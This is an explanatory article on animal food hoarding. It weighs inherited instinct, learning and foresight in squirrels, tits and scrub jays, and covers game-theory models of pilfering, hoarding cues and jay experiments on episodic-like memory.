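# Food hoarding in animals: instinct, learning or planning for the future

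## What is food hoarding, and what would count as planning it?

Food hoarding is storing food to eat later. Squirrels, hamsters, bees, jays and many small songbirds do it. A single squirrel can bury up to 3,000 nuts in a season, according to Scientific American's *Do Squirrels Remember Where They Buried Their Nuts?*. Nuts and seeds are plentiful in autumn and scarce in winter, and stored food lets an animal eat in both seasons.

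A squirrel born in spring buries nuts in its first autumn, before it has seen a winter, so nothing in its own life can have taught it that the food will run out. The Harvard psychologist Daniel Gilbert thinks it doesn't know this. In a conversation that Chedd (2009) wrote up for American public television in *Squirrels Bury Nuts, But Are They Planning Ahead?*, Gilbert said that when the days get shorter and less light reaches the squirrel's eye, its brain runs a "nut burying program". He was speaking informally and gave no evidence, but he fairly described the view that hoarding needs no thought of the future. An older squirrel has lived through a winter, gone back to its stores and found some of them gone. It may have learned from that, and it may even look ahead to the next winter.

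Hoarding means storing food in any way, and caching means hiding it for later use. A cache is one hidden item or a handful of them. A larder hoarder, such as a bee or hamster, brings everything to one place that it can defend. A scatter hoarder hides items singly or in small groups in many places. *Responses of coal tits (Periparus ater) to aversive food* (O'Hagan, Donley and colleagues, 2025) describes this as typical of animals that cannot defend a central store. Among squirrels, the American red squirrel heaps pine cones at the foot of a home tree, the eastern gray squirrel spreads its nuts over a wide area, and some squirrels combine the two methods.

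Recovery is returning to a cache and taking the food out. Pilfering is when another animal, or an experimenter imitating one, takes the cached food. *Cache Pilfering Risks Vary With Seed Species and Pilferers* reports that among rodents, pilfering harms scatter hoarders, whose caches are unguarded, more than larder hoarders, who defend theirs fiercely. However, a single thief is unlikely to find all of a scatter hoarder's caches.

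### One jay, two hiding places

A hypothetical jay hides nuts every evening and eats them the next morning. It has two hiding places, a hollow stump and a crack in a wall. A rat empties the stump every night but never gets into the wall. After a month, the jay hides all its nuts in the wall. At least three processes could have produced that habit.

Selection spreads inherited tendencies that raise reproduction. Suppose that, over thousands of generations, jays that stored food at ground level lost more of it, starved more often and left fewer young. Jays now hatch reluctant to store food near the ground, and this jay avoided the stump from its first evening, although it had never lost a nut and knew nothing about rats. Selection cannot have fitted the jay to this particular stump, which is far younger than the reluctance. Selection adapts animals to conditions that stay the same for many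 generations, such as the dangers of the ground or the shortening of the days before winter.

An animal learns from consequences within its own lifetime. On this account, the jay first stored food in both places. Morning after morning it found the stump empty and the wall full, and its tendency to store food in the stump weakened. It now flies to the wall at dusk because the wall attracts it more, not because it is thinking about the next day. The difficulty with this account is that a whole night passes between hiding the nut and discovering the loss. One proposed answer is mnemonic association, in which the sight of the empty stump reminds the jay of hiding a nut there, and the disappointment weakens its tendency to do so again. In *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023) contrast mnemonic association with mental time travel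 as the two main explanations of what real jays do.

Foresight, or future planning, means choosing an action because the animal represents a future situation in which that action will matter. At dusk, a jay with foresight imagines being hungry the next morning, with the stump bare and the nuts still in the wall, and chooses the wall for that reason.

The jays all fill the wall, so an observer can tell them apart only if something changes. Suppose the rat finds a way into the wall and stops raiding the stump. A jay that acts only on the inherited reluctance keeps filling the wall for the rest of its life, while a jay that learns from results switches to the stump after several bad mornings. A jay with foresight could switch that same evening if it saw the rat climb out of the wall. Even that would not be clear evidence of foresight, because the sight of the rat might frighten a bird away from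 the wall without the bird thinking about its next meal.

In *The evolution of foresight* (2007), the psychologists Suddendorf and Corballis rank the possibilities by how much flexibility they give. Inherited dispositions suit lasting patterns such as the seasons, and a hibernating animal may hoard for a winter it has never experienced. These dispositions work poorly when the pattern changes, as it may under climate change. Learning lets an individual adjust to local conditions. The most flexible option is what Suddendorf and Corballis call mental time travel, the ability to mentally relive past events and imagine experiencing possible future ones. One animal could combine these: a jay might inherit the urge to hide food, learn which places are safe, and look ahead only occasionally or never.

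### Why the habit evolved, and what runs it today

A squirrel could bury nuts both because natural selection favoured the behaviour and because it foresees the winter. The first explanation is about why the behaviour evolved and the second is about what produces it in the animal now, which biologists treat as separate questions. As *Tinbergen's four questions* (Nesse, 2018) recounts, the biologist Ernst Mayr distinguished "proximate" questions, about how a mechanism works, from "ultimate" ones, about why organisms are the way they are. In 1963 Niko Tinbergen, who studied animal behaviour, expanded this into four questions.

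For the jay, the four questions are roughly these. What in its brain, body and surroundings makes it hide a nut this evening? How does caching develop as a young jay grows up? How did caching affect the survival and reproduction of its ancestors? What earlier behaviour did caching evolve from? The first two questions are proximate and the last two are evolutionary.

Nesse uses fever as an example. A full explanation describes both how the body detects an infection and raises its temperature, and what advantage the capacity for fever gives. Ben‐Dor and Barkai (2026), in *Through Time and Across Traits*, argue more generally that Tinbergen's questions complement one another, and that many apparent disagreements disappear once the two sides see that they are answering different questions.

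Natural selection can fully explain why jays evolved to store food even when foresight is part of what prompts a jay to store it at dusk. A brain that can represent tomorrow's breakfast is itself a product of evolution. For example, a person who fills a freezer in November is acting on both an evolved appetite and a plan.

The choice is only partly false, though, because people also use "selection" or "instinct" to make a claim about the present mechanism, that an inherited response to a present cue is enough to produce the behaviour. Gilbert's remark about daylight is a claim of this kind, and it does compete with foresight. If shortening days are enough to make a squirrel dig, we don't need to suppose it has an idea of winter to explain the digging. Proof that caching helps jays survive would leave the mechanism open. Proof that jays inherit an urge to cache would reveal part of the mechanism,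 but they might still use foresight to choose what to hide and where.

### Learning with and without a model

Only some kinds of learning provide what an animal needs for foresight. The standard terms for distinguishing them come from reinforcement learning, a mathematical framework for learning by reward, which Brea and colleagues apply to caching birds. Its central concept is the policy, a rule that determines which action to take in each situation. The jay's policy might be to go to the wall at dusk when it has a nut in its beak.

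Model-free learning strengthens or weakens actions by their results, without predicting what will happen next. Experience changes the policy directly, and the past survives only in the strength of the animal's tendencies. Some invented numbers show how this goes. Let the jay's tendency to use each place start at 0.5. Each morning moves that number a fifth of the way towards 1 if the nuts are there, and a fifth of the way towards 0 if they are gone:

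new tendency = old tendency + 0.2 × (result − old tendency)

The jay stores nuts in both places for five nights. The stump's number is then about 0.16 and the wall's about 0.84, and the jay starts putting everything in the place with the higher number. Now the rat moves to the wall. The wall's number shrinks by a fifth every morning, while the stump's stays the same because the jay no longer goes there and cannot find out that it has become safe. The wall's number falls below the stump's after eight mornings of loss. The figures are arbitrary, but any jay that learns this way leaves the wall only after losing food there, and never because it expects a rat.

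In model-based learning, an animal learns how the world responds to its actions and uses that knowledge to compare possible futures. Brea and colleagues describe the knowledge as causal information of the form "doing A in state B has consequences C with probability P". A jay might know, for example, that nuts left in the stump at dusk are nearly always gone by dawn, while nuts left in the wall are still there. At dusk it can compare the mornings that the two choices would lead to. If it finds out that the rat has moved, it updates that one fact and its choice changes at once. Likewise, if it knows it will wake up with plenty of nuts but few worms, it can hide worms tonight, whereas a model-free jay must first experience mornings when hidden worms turned out to be the better find.

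Brea and colleagues add a further type, buffer-based learning, in which the animal records the sequence of past events and replays it, for instance to repeat whatever worked. They argue that planning and mental time travel require a model or a buffer. On this view, a purely model-free learner has no foresight, however sensible its hoard looks. But an animal that has a model does not necessarily plan, since it could use the model only to adjust its habits between bouts of hoarding and then act at dusk on habit alone. A good memory does not show that an animal plans either. Cached food is out of sight, so any hoarder that does not search at random has to keep track of where it put things, and a model-free learner can do that too.

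### Standards of proof

The best-known claim against foresight in animals is the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, which holds that only humans can act for a need they do not currently feel. *Mental Time Travel and the Evolution of the Human Mind* (Suddendorf and Corballis, 1997) named it after Wolfgang Köhler, who studied problem-solving in chimpanzees, and two later proponents, Norbert Bischof and Doris Bischof-Köhler. Under this hypothesis, animals can still anticipate a good deal. An animal can look for water, search its memory and perhaps work out a plan, but only once it is thirsty. Zebras therefore have little to fear from a lion that has just eaten, while a human who has just eaten may still hunt them.

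Suddendorf and Corballis suspected a more general limit behind this. An animal may be unable to hold in mind any state that conflicts with its present one, much as three-year-old children have trouble recalling a belief they have since given up. A sated animal would then be unable to grasp that it will be hungry again. Their evidence was mostly anecdotal and, as they acknowledged, thin. Of the 73 specialists Suddendorf first surveyed, only five offered observations that they thought might contradict the hypothesis, and none of these was a clear case. The specialists worked largely with primates, which limits what the survey can show about hoarding.

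A well-fed squirrel that buries a nut is providing for later hunger, but hoarding alone does not refute the hypothesis. Suddendorf and Corballis pointed out that hibernating animals prepare for a winter they have never experienced, so such preparation can be instinctive and need not involve imagining the future. To count as planning, a choice would have to follow a future need that differs from the present one.

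This is hard to arrange, partly because, as they admit, nobody had clearly defined a "need" or "drive". If the jay is hungry at both dusk and dawn, its present hunger may be enough to explain its hoarding. A tester has to make the bird's evening appetite differ from its morning appetite. Specific satiety offers a way to do this, because an animal that has just eaten a lot of one food loses its appetite for that food but not for others. If a jay that was full of nuts in the evening still hid nuts because it would want them in the morning, it would be acting against its present appetite. Experimenters later tried to create this situation with scrub jays, North American members of the crow family.

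The spoon test, proposed by the psychologist Endel Tulving in 2005, is another test of foresight. According to *A spoon full of studies helps the comparison go down* (2014), a review of the research that followed, he took the idea from an Estonian children's story. A girl dreams of a birthday party where the guests need their own spoons to eat chocolate pudding, and she has none. The next evening she goes to bed holding a spoon. A subject passes the test if it obtains or keeps an object that, like the girl's spoon, is useless at the time and can help only later and somewhere else. Tulving believed that mental time travel was uniquely human, and he accepted that an animal's success would "force the rejection" of that belief.

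An animal could meet one of these standards and not the other. The spoon test requires an animal to prepare for a need at another time and place, but the animal may already feel that need. The girl in the story presumably wants pudding at bedtime too. A hungry ape that saves a tool for a later meal could therefore pass the spoon test without contradicting the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. A jay that hid the food it would want later, instead of the food it wanted now, would be evidence against the hypothesis even though it carried no tool. Learning can also make an animal appear to meet either standard. An animal that has often used a tool to get food may come to like the tool and pick it up for that reason alone.

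In their 2007 paper, Suddendorf and Corballis set stricter conditions. The behaviour must be voluntary, and it must solve a problem that has not yet arisen. The tester must also rule out chance, inherited predispositions, learned responses to present cues, and the use of general knowledge. The last exclusion is the most open to dispute. One jay might know that food in a certain stump disappears overnight, and so hide its nuts elsewhere. Another might do the same because it imagines finding the stump empty tomorrow. Both seem to choose with the future in mind, which is all that foresight in the ordinary sense requires, but only the second would be a mental time traveller. Suddendorf and Corballis accept that nobody can observe another creature's experience directly, so they look for flexibility in situations the animal has not met before. They regard tests of whether a skill transfers to a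 different domain as the strongest kind.

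## How much of hoarding is built in?

Natural selection can spread an urge to store food only if animals that store leave more offspring than those that don't, and this may not be the case when neighbours can find the hidden food. A bird that stored nothing could save itself the work and live partly on what others had hidden. If such birds left more offspring, their habit would spread until no bird stored anything.

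In 1978 the behavioural ecologists Malte Andersson and John Krebs analysed the evolution of hoarding with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others do. Vinken (2024) summarises their answer in *Energy Management and Foraging Behaviour in Food Hoarding Paridae*, a doctoral thesis on tits and chickadees. Hoarding can evolve in a group that also contains non-hoarders if an item is worth more stored than left where it was, and if the hoarder is more likely than the non-hoarders to recover it.

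A simple version of the condition compares a hoarder with a cheat in the same flock. Let b be the value of an item in winter and c the cost of hiding it. Let h be the chance that the hoarder recovers an item it hid, and n the chance that any one other member of the flock finds that item. Hoarder and cheat both help themselves to everyone else's stores, so the only difference between them lies in the hoarder's own items. The hoarder does better when

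h × b − c > n × b, which is the same as h − n > c / b

For hoarding to be worthwhile, the hoarder's advantage over other animals in finding its own food must be greater than what it gives up to hide an item, as a fraction of the item's value.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Five tits share a wood. Four hoard, and one cheats by eating the others' seeds without hiding any. A seed provides 10 units of energy in January and takes 1 unit to hide, so hoarding beats cheating only if a hoarder's chance of finding a seed it hid is more than 10 percentage points higher than another bird's. Each hoarder hides 100 seeds and later finds 30 of them, while each of the other birds finds 10. The rest sprout, rot or are eaten by mice. A hoarder eats 30 of its own seeds and 10 from each of the other three hoarders. These 60 seeds give it 600 units, or 500 after subtracting the energy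 used for hiding. The cheat eats 10 seeds from each of the four hoarders and gets 400 units, so hoarding is better. If every bird instead found 14 of each hoarder's 100 seeds, hoarders and the cheat would each eat 56, but each hoarder would end up 100 units behind because it used that energy to hide seeds.

Even then, the cheat would have done better by hoarding. It would have eaten 14 of its own seeds on top of the 56, and had 600 units left after subtracting the 100 it used on hoarding. By cheating it gets 560, which is 40 less but still more than the 460 its flockmates each end up with. Whether cheating spreads therefore depends on whether a bird competes mainly with its own flock or with birds from many flocks. Tom Smulders argued along these lines in 1998. According to Vinken, he held that hoarding can evolve without a strict individual advantage, as long as groups with hoarders do better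 than groups without. Hoarding is more likely to benefit the individual in a small flock. In a flock of 20 that found the same 70 seeds in every 100, each bird would find only three or four of its own, worth about 35 units, which is less than the 100 it used on hoarding.

Hoarders do seem to be better than other animals at finding the food they have stored themselves. Grey squirrels can smell buried nuts and often bury their own close to those of other squirrels, but Jacobs (1991) found that captive squirrels took more nuts from sites they had chosen themselves than from sites other squirrels had chosen. A model of dominance supports the same conclusion indirectly. In many winter flocks, a dominant bird can rob a subordinate, but not the reverse. Brodin, Lundborg and Clark (2001), in *The effect of dominance on food hoarding*, modelled such a pair and found that if hoarders have no advantage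 in finding their own caches, the dominant bird should store nothing and live partly by theft. When they gave the subordinate a four-to-one advantage in finding its own caches, the best plan was for the dominant to store about 23,000 items and the subordinate about 31,600. They knew of no species in which high-ranking animals do not store food, and concluded that real hoarders must have some such advantage. It could come from memory, from a private hoarding area, or from each bird's own preference for certain hiding places.

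Vander Wall and Jenkins (2003), in *Reciprocal pilferage and the evolution of food-hoarding behavior*, surveyed the literature and found that hoarders are often better than other animals at recovering their own caches, yet lose between 2 and 30 per cent of them each day. At 2 per cent a day, about one cache in six would survive for three months. At 30 per cent, about 3 per cent would be left after ten days. *Are High Pilferage Rates Influenced by Experimental Design* mentions a report of tree squirrels losing more than 95 per cent within 24 hours. Vander Wall and Jenkins propose that scatter hoarders partly make up for their losses by stealing from one another. Larder hoarders can avoid most such losses. Among red squirrels at Kluane in the Yukon, *Intraspecific cache pilferage by larder-hoarding red squirrel* (2011) found that only 14 per cent of individuals stole, and that stolen cones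 made up 0.3 per cent of those in store.

### Animals with nothing to learn from

A hoarding habit can spread under this condition whether or not the bird plans its hoard. Researchers can test how much of the habit an animal inherits by raising it with nothing to hoard.

Around 1960, the Austrian ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt kept young European red squirrels alone in wire cages on liquid food, so that they never handled a nut or dug in soil. When he later gave them nuts, they ate some and carried others around as if looking for a place to put them. A squirrel would scratch at the bare floor, put the nut down and push at it with its snout. It also made the raking and patting movements with its forepaws that normally cover a nut with earth, although there was no earth and the nut stayed in full view.

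These squirrels could not have copied the sequence from others or learned it from its results. They also completed it although nothing got buried, which suggests that each movement sets off the next without any check on whether the nut is hidden. But the experiment does not rule out every kind of learning. The American psychologist Daniel Lehrman had objected to isolation experiments on the grounds that an animal raised alone can still practise with its own body. A caged squirrel scratches, grips and pushes things, which may help it develop some of the movements used in burying. It is much harder to see how such practice would teach it to perform them in the right order and direct them at a nut.

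Other animals provide for a future they know nothing about in much the same way. Clayton, Emery and Dickinson, in *The Prospective Cognition of Food Caching and Recovery by Western Scrub-Jays*, cite warblers from two German populations, one of which migrates south-west towards Africa and the other west to Britain. Young birds bred in captivity headed in the same direction as their parents' population, wherever they were raised. The paper also cites solitary wasps that stock a nest with food for their young. A small disturbance during this work disrupts the whole sequence, although a wasp that understood what the food was for ought to be able to correct the problem.

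Comparisons between related species also suggest that hoarding is partly inherited. In Europe, coal tits, marsh tits, willow tits and crested tits regularly hoard, while blue tits and great tits do not. Vinken cites evidence that hoarding arose only once in the tit family, in the common ancestor of the species that do it now. The hoarders tend to live in northern woods with more seasonal food, so the species also differ in experience. But all six occur in Britain, where a blue tit may spend the winter in the same garden as a coal tit and still not hoard.

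### Cutting out the embryo

Some squirrels treat acorns in a way that looks like planning. Most white oaks drop acorns that germinate soon after they fall, which uses up the food a squirrel would want later. Red oak acorns stay dormant until spring. Eastern grey squirrels, fox squirrels and several Asian species bite the embryo out of a white oak acorn before they bury it. This takes a few seconds, and the acorn then usually fails to sprout and stays edible into winter.

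A squirrel could learn to cut out an acorn's embryo before burying it, but only slowly, by finding spoiled acorns months after burying them whole. The evidence suggests that it doesn't need to learn this. *Behavioural responses to acorn germination by tree squirrels in an old forest* (Xiao and Zhang, 2012) describes an experiment that Michael Steele and colleagues published in 2006 with grey squirrels, some caught in the wild and some naive. Both groups preferred to hoard dormant red-oak acorns, and the naive squirrels cut the embryos out of white-oak acorns that had begun to germinate. Since those acorns had already sprouted, the root may have triggered the cutting.

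Xiao and Zhang used a forest in south-west China as a natural version of the same test. White oaks had been gone from it for at least several hundred years, and the nearest ones grew at least 5 kilometres away, so the local red-cheeked squirrels had probably never met their acorns. In autumn 2009 they put out 21 batches of 50 acorns, each acorn with a numbered tag on a thin wire, then searched within about 30 metres to see which ones the squirrels had eaten or buried. The squirrels buried most of them. They often cut out the embryos of white-oak acorns, and more often once the root was showing, but only occasionally cut out those of the dormant acorns of local species.

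Squirrels have good reason to remove the embryos from some acorns. Xiao and Zhang planted 175 acorns from which three squirrel species had removed the embryos, along with 50 intact ones, and dug them up three months later. The acorns without embryos had germinated much less often. Most had produced nothing or a few thin roots, and they were still edible.

The squirrels in the Chinese forest were wild, and nobody knew their individual histories. Some might have come from a wood with white oaks, or learned about sprouting from another kind of nut. The naive grey squirrels make those explanations less likely, and together the two studies make a strong case that squirrels inherit the response. The response may also have persisted in that forest for centuries after it stopped being useful, which would be surprising if each generation had to learn it.

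The ability to remember where food is hidden is also partly inherited. Mountain chickadees in the Sierra Nevada of California hide seeds in autumn and depend on them in the snow. Carrie Branch, Vladimir Pravosudov and colleagues set out groups of feeders for wild birds, allowed each bird to open only one of them, and recorded how well it learned which one. In 2022 they reported that the best and worst performers differed in genes connected with the growth of nerve cells and with the hippocampus, a brain region that supports memory for places. This association identifies candidate genes but does not show what they do. Chickadees inherit an ability to learn, but each bird still has to find out from its own experience where a particular seed is.

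### What switches hoarding on

Gilbert's informal account is that shortening days start a nut-burying routine in the squirrel's brain. Experiments give this some support, though much of it comes from birds and hamsters. Vinken reviews studies in which tits and chickadees hoarded more when kept on short days than on long ones. Hoarding also rises in the phase of the yearly cycle when the birds' reproductive system is ready to respond to lengthening days. Siberian hamsters also store more under short days.

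Temperature is a less consistent cue than day length. Some studies link cold to more hoarding in tits and others find no effect. This would be expected if natural selection shaped which cue the birds respond to, since a mild week in November is a poor guide to the weather in January, while day length follows the same course every year. In British records of trapped and weighed tits, Vinken found that day length predicted body mass better than recent temperature did. Birds fatten for winter as well as storing food for it, and day length may set the timing of both.

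Hormones and fuel use seem to signal when to hoard. Researchers in the 1940s, working largely with laboratory rats, proposed that an animal begins to hoard when its energy deficit passes some threshold. This deficit differs from ordinary hunger and builds up over days or weeks. Later work didn't fit this very well, because animals sometimes hoard more without losing weight, or put on fat without hoarding less. In 2003 Timothy Bartness and Diane Day suggested instead that the trigger is the flow of energy. Chemical signals circulate when the body moves fuel from the liver or from fat to the tissues that burn it, and under their hypothesis these signals raise the urge to store food. An animal in a cold burrow burns fuel faster, so it would hoard more even if its weight stayed the same.

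Hamsters can rely heavily on hoarding when mealtimes are short. Phillips, Robinson and Davey, in *Food hoarding behaviour in the golden hamster (Mesocricetus auratus)*, gave hamsters access to food for only a limited time. The hamsters carried more food away but did not eat more at each meal. Those that could keep their hoard held their weight at about the level of hamsters with unlimited food, while those whose hoard was removed rapidly lost weight. Carrying food home is a good response to short mealtimes in the wild, where no experimenter removes the hoard, but the hamsters that lost their hoards would have done better to eat more at each meal.

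The yearly rhythm of hoarding in tits is harder to explain by outside conditions alone. A single tit may store between 45,000 and 150,000 items in a year, with a peak in autumn and a decline as winter sets in, although winter nights are longer and colder. Either the urge to hoard fades or the birds run out of things to store. To find out which, Vinken asked more than 600 volunteers in Britain, the United States and Canada to record how often birds at their garden feeders ate food and how often they hoarded it. If lack of food caused the decline, birds with a full feeder should have kept hoarding through the winter. Their hoarding declined too, only slightly later than in the wild. Vinken concludes that either the feeders did not supply enough to prevent the decline or the birds are less motivated in winter. Lower motivation would fit an inherited timetable, but the volunteers could not see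 what food the birds were finding elsewhere, so lack of food remains a possible cause.

### Storing with no return

If an inherited urge drives hoarding, animals should sometimes store things that are no use to them. Clayton and colleagues report that scrub jays hide inedible objects such as stones when they have no suitable food to hide. They take this as a sign that the jays' motivation to cache is innate and compulsive. Their birds were hand-raised, and nobody had trained them to hide food or to look for it later.

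The jays also kept hiding food in an earlier experiment in which they were never rewarded for it at recovery, as Thom and Clayton (2014) describe in *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)*. Thom and Clayton conclude that separate systems drive jays to eat and to cache, and that the caching system is rather inflexible.

Thom and Clayton tested whether jays care how long they will have to wait for their food. Eight jays could hide mealworms, which spoil quickly, in three trays that were returned to them after 1 hour, 25 hours and 49 hours. A bird that wanted fresh worms or feared thieves should have favoured the first tray, but after eight rounds the jays showed no preference. In a second experiment, a single tray came back after either 7 minutes or 26 hours, and the jays hid an average of 5.24 worms for the short wait and 4.97 for the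 long one. Thom and Clayton caution that a small experiment that finds no difference proves little, and that the birds may never have learned when each tray would come back. But the results are what one would expect if the decision to hide a worm depends on having a worm and a place to put it.

A bird's appetite when it caches also matters. Clayton and colleagues describe a test in which jays first ate their fill of peanuts or dog biscuit, ground to a powder so that they could not hide it. Afterwards they cached less overall, and especially less of the food they had just eaten. A full stomach today should make no difference to a bird storing peanuts for next week. In this respect caching varies with current appetite, as eating does, and experimenters who later looked for foresight in jays had to account for this effect.

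Jays do change what they hide and where they hide it after bad recoveries, as the next section describes, but their urge to hide something persists without reward.

### Squirrels that weigh, sort and turn their backs

Squirrels vary how they store food, so their hoarding is not a fixed routine. Robin and Jacobs (2022) review many of these adjustments in *The socioeconomics of food hoarding in wild squirrels*. Wild fox squirrels judge a nut's weight with particular movements of the paws and head. They carry heavier nuts farther, and they spread out the kinds they prefer so that a thief who finds one is less likely to find the next. Eastern gray squirrels bury preferred food in the open, where predators are a greater danger but other squirrels are less likely to search, and keep less valued food under the trees. In captivity they choose what to store by a combination of seed traits, and tend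 to store kinds they have not already stored, which gives them a more varied hoard.

Fox squirrels also sort their nuts by species, burying each kind in its own cluster even when researchers handed them over in a jumbled order. Robin and Jacobs call this "spatial chunking". Studies of laboratory rodents suggest that it should help recall, but those studies don't establish whether it helps fox squirrels find their nuts. Radio tags in acorns have shown that squirrels, presumably gray squirrels, move them several times after first burying them.

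*Food Availability and Animal Space Use Both Determine Cache Density*, a study of Eurasian red squirrels, found high and stable cache densities around nest trees in years when food was plentiful. Its model predicts that a hoarder should spread its caches more thinly when food is scarce and every animal is searching for it.

Squirrels also cache differently when other squirrels are around. Gray squirrels change the spacing of their caches and turn their backs on squirrels nearby. As more squirrels gather at a food patch, each returns to it faster between caches and so spends less effort hiding each item. Cape ground squirrels, a burrowing species of southern Africa, cache more when others are paying less attention. Gray squirrels also go through the motions of covering sites where they have buried nothing. The National Wildlife Federation's *Baffling the Bandits* reports that squirrels in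 Pennsylvania usually covered the empty site before burying the nut, while those in Connecticut usually did so afterwards. Sylvia Halkin, one of the biologists who studied this, said the difference raises the question of whether squirrels learn the behavior or inherit a tendency toward it.

Squirrels' behaviour is therefore not fixed, but its flexibility need not involve any thought of winter. An inherited policy, in the previous section's sense of something that turns situations into actions, can respond to many features of a situation at once. Suppose a fox squirrel inherits a tendency to walk 5 metres for every gram in its mouth (an invented figure). It will carry a 2-gram acorn 10 metres and a 10-gram walnut 50 metres, so its valuable nuts will end up far from the tree, near which thieves are most common. The squirrel needs only a sense of weight. It doesn't have to foresee the benefit,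 which comes months later, because selection favoured ancestors that walked roughly the right distance per gram.

Similar rules could explain much of the rest. A squirrel that loses interest in burying a kind of nut it has just buried will build up a varied hoard. It can turn away from an onlooker it sees without any idea of a future theft. Sorting nuts by species requires more, since the squirrel has to remember where it put the last hazelnut, but that memory only has to cover the past few hours. Robin and Jacobs cite evidence that gray squirrels in England chose where to cache by prior rules of thumb and did not respond to changing cues about immediate danger.

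One case looks more like prediction. Female North American red squirrels have larger litters in years with a heavy cone crop, before there are cones to store. Robin and Jacobs say the females appear able to perceive the coming crop. Something in the trees, perhaps the buds or young cones, must already differ in such years, and a response to that difference would be enough to explain the larger litters.

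Simple rules can produce realistic hoarding. Vinken simulated small birds in winter on a computer, with a varying food supply, falling temperatures and fat loss overnight. Each bird chose whether to eat, rest, hoard or retrieve food based on its stomach contents, its fat reserves or some combination of these. Vinken compared 24 versions of the decision rule. Birds that hoarded only what was left over after eating, and that responded to information about their fat, reproduced the patterns of hoarding and retrieval that field workers see over a winter day. This match shows that such a rule is sufficient for short-term hoarding, but real tits might follow a more complicated one with the same result. The simulations don't address the autumn hoard or the choice of hiding place.

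Some adjustments depend on the animal's past experience. According to Robin and Jacobs, captive Siberian chipmunks switch to scatter hoarding after heavy losses from a larder. This could still be an inherited reaction, in which an emptied larder triggers scatter hoarding in any chipmunk, whatever its history. Or the chipmunk could have learned that this larder is a bad place to put food. A single switch is not enough to tell which explanation is right. To find out, an experimenter has to control what each animal finds when it returns to its stores, and then watch what it hides next.

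## What do jays remember about their stores, and does experience change what they store?

Experiments on western scrub-jays let researchers control when the birds return to their stores and what they find there. A jay gets a bowl of food and a caching tray, which is an ice-cube tray filled with sand and surrounded by Lego bricks so that the bird can tell it from other trays. After about 15 minutes the experimenter takes the tray away and records what the jay hid in each compartment. The experimenter returns the tray hours or days later, and can first leave the food alone, remove it or replace it with something worse. Unlike wild jays, these birds cannot choose when to return to a cache, but Clayton and colleagues report that this does not seem to stop them hiding food or looking for it.

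Scrub jays are well suited to studies of memory for stored food because they hide perishable insects as well as nuts. In California's Central Valley, temperatures range from below 10°C to above 40°C, so hidden insects keep much longer in some weeks than in others. A jay that remembered what it had hidden in each place and how long ago, as well as where, would waste less effort digging up rotten insects.

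### Worms, peanuts and a five-day wait

Clayton and Dickinson (1998), in *Episodic-like memory during cache recovery by scrub jays*, tested whether jays remember all this. They used peanuts, which keep, and wax worms (moth larvae), which jays prefer when fresh but which soon rot. A jay hid one food in one half of a tray while a clear cover blocked the other half. After 120 hours it hid the other food in the other half, and four hours later it got the whole tray back. The worms were then 4 hours old and still good if the jay had hidden them second, or 124 hours old and inedible if it had hidden them first.

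Before the tests, three groups of jays had different experiences with stored worms. One group had learned, over at least four pairs of trials, that worms were rotten after 124 hours. For the second group, the experimenters always swapped old worms for fresh ones before returning the tray, so these jays never learned that worms spoil. For the third group, the old worms were gone when the tray came back, as if stolen. In the tests, the experimenters removed all the food and put in fresh sand, so that the birds could not see or smell it, and recorded where each jay probed with its bill.

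In the group that knew about rotting, 80 per cent of the birds went first to the worm side when the worms were 4 hours old, and all of them went first to the peanut side when the worms were 124 hours old. Every bird that had only ever found fresh worms went first to the worm side after both delays. The birds whose old worms had vanished all tried the worm side first after the short delay, but 29 per cent of them switched to the peanut side after the long one. The groups were small. Clayton and Dickinson left out three of the eight birds in the first group because those birds had not stored both foods during the tests, so 80 per cent means four birds out of five.

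The second group shows that jays did not switch to peanuts just because they forget worms faster than peanuts. The divided tray also prevented them from choosing by familiarity, that is, from searching for worms when the tray seemed familiar and for peanuts when they had half forgotten it. Each bird had seen the tray four hours before the test, whichever food it had hidden first, so it could not judge from the tray's familiarity whether the worms were still good. It had to combine the kind of food, the side of the tray and the time since it hid the food there.

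### Why the memory is called "episodic-like"

Tulving, who later devised the spoon test, distinguished episodic memory, the memory of particular events in one's own life, from general knowledge. Davies and Clayton (2024), in *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, illustrate the difference with Clive Wearing, a man who effectively lost his hippocampus to a viral infection. He can still play the organ and conduct a choir, but he forgets what happened seconds ago and cannot imagine his future. In healthy people, brain scans show much the same activity during remembering the past and imagining the future, which is one reason researchers interested in foresight study memory in jays. If both abilities depend on the same mechanisms, an animal with one may well have the other, although the human evidence cannot establish that for a bird.

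Tulving came to define episodic memory by the conscious feeling of reliving an event. There is no agreed way to detect that feeling in an animal that cannot talk, so Clayton and Dickinson called what they had found "episodic-like" memory, meaning memory of what happened, where and when, as shown by the animal's behaviour. The term leaves open whether a jay relives hiding a worm, and whether all species that pass the tests do so by the same means.

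Clayton and her colleagues later set out further requirements, including that the what, the where and the when must belong to a single memory. Suppose a jay hides worms in a stump on Monday and more worms in a wall on Thursday. Jays can tell which of two such caches is older. They could not do this if each place merely reminded them of worms, and worms reminded them of both days.

Another requirement is flexibility, which means that the animal can use the memory in ways it had no reason to prepare for when the event happened. Brea and colleagues describe a test of this that Clayton and Dickinson published in 2003. Jays that had previously found crickets still fresh after three days stocked a new tray on each of three days, with peanuts in one half and crickets in the other. They got the first tray back on day four and the second on day five, both with decayed crickets. On day six they got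 the third tray, which they had not seen since they filled it, and they searched it less for crickets than for peanuts.

These jays hid crickets in the third tray before they learned that crickets spoil sooner than they had expected. Their memory of stocking it therefore cannot have been just an instruction to go back for the crickets in three days. They combined an older memory with newer knowledge, and they still looked for crickets that they had hidden recently. This does not show that they thought ahead. Two bad experiences could have made them dislike three-day-old crickets and avoid any place where they remembered having some. The computer model by Brea and colleagues reproduces the result in roughly this way.

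### Looking for what is still there

Jays also seem to know what food they will find when they search. In another experiment by Clayton and Dickinson, jays hid three peanuts and three pieces of dog biscuit in separate halves of each of two trays. Three hours later they could take the peanuts out of tray A and the biscuit out of tray B, which left only biscuit in A and only peanuts in B. The experimenters then fed them powdered biscuit until they lost their appetite for it, removed the remaining food and let them search both trays.

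A jay guided by simple association should have gone to the wrong tray. It had come across peanuts at tray A six times, three times while hiding them and three times while recovering them, but only three times at tray B. If peanuts drew it to the tray that it linked with them most often, it would have searched A, which it had already emptied of peanuts. Children under 20 months old make this sort of mistake. In a simpler version with two toys in two boxes, they mostly chose the box from which they had just seen someone remove the toy. The jays searched more in tray B, and on the side where the peanuts should still have been. (For some birds the experimenters swapped the foods around.)

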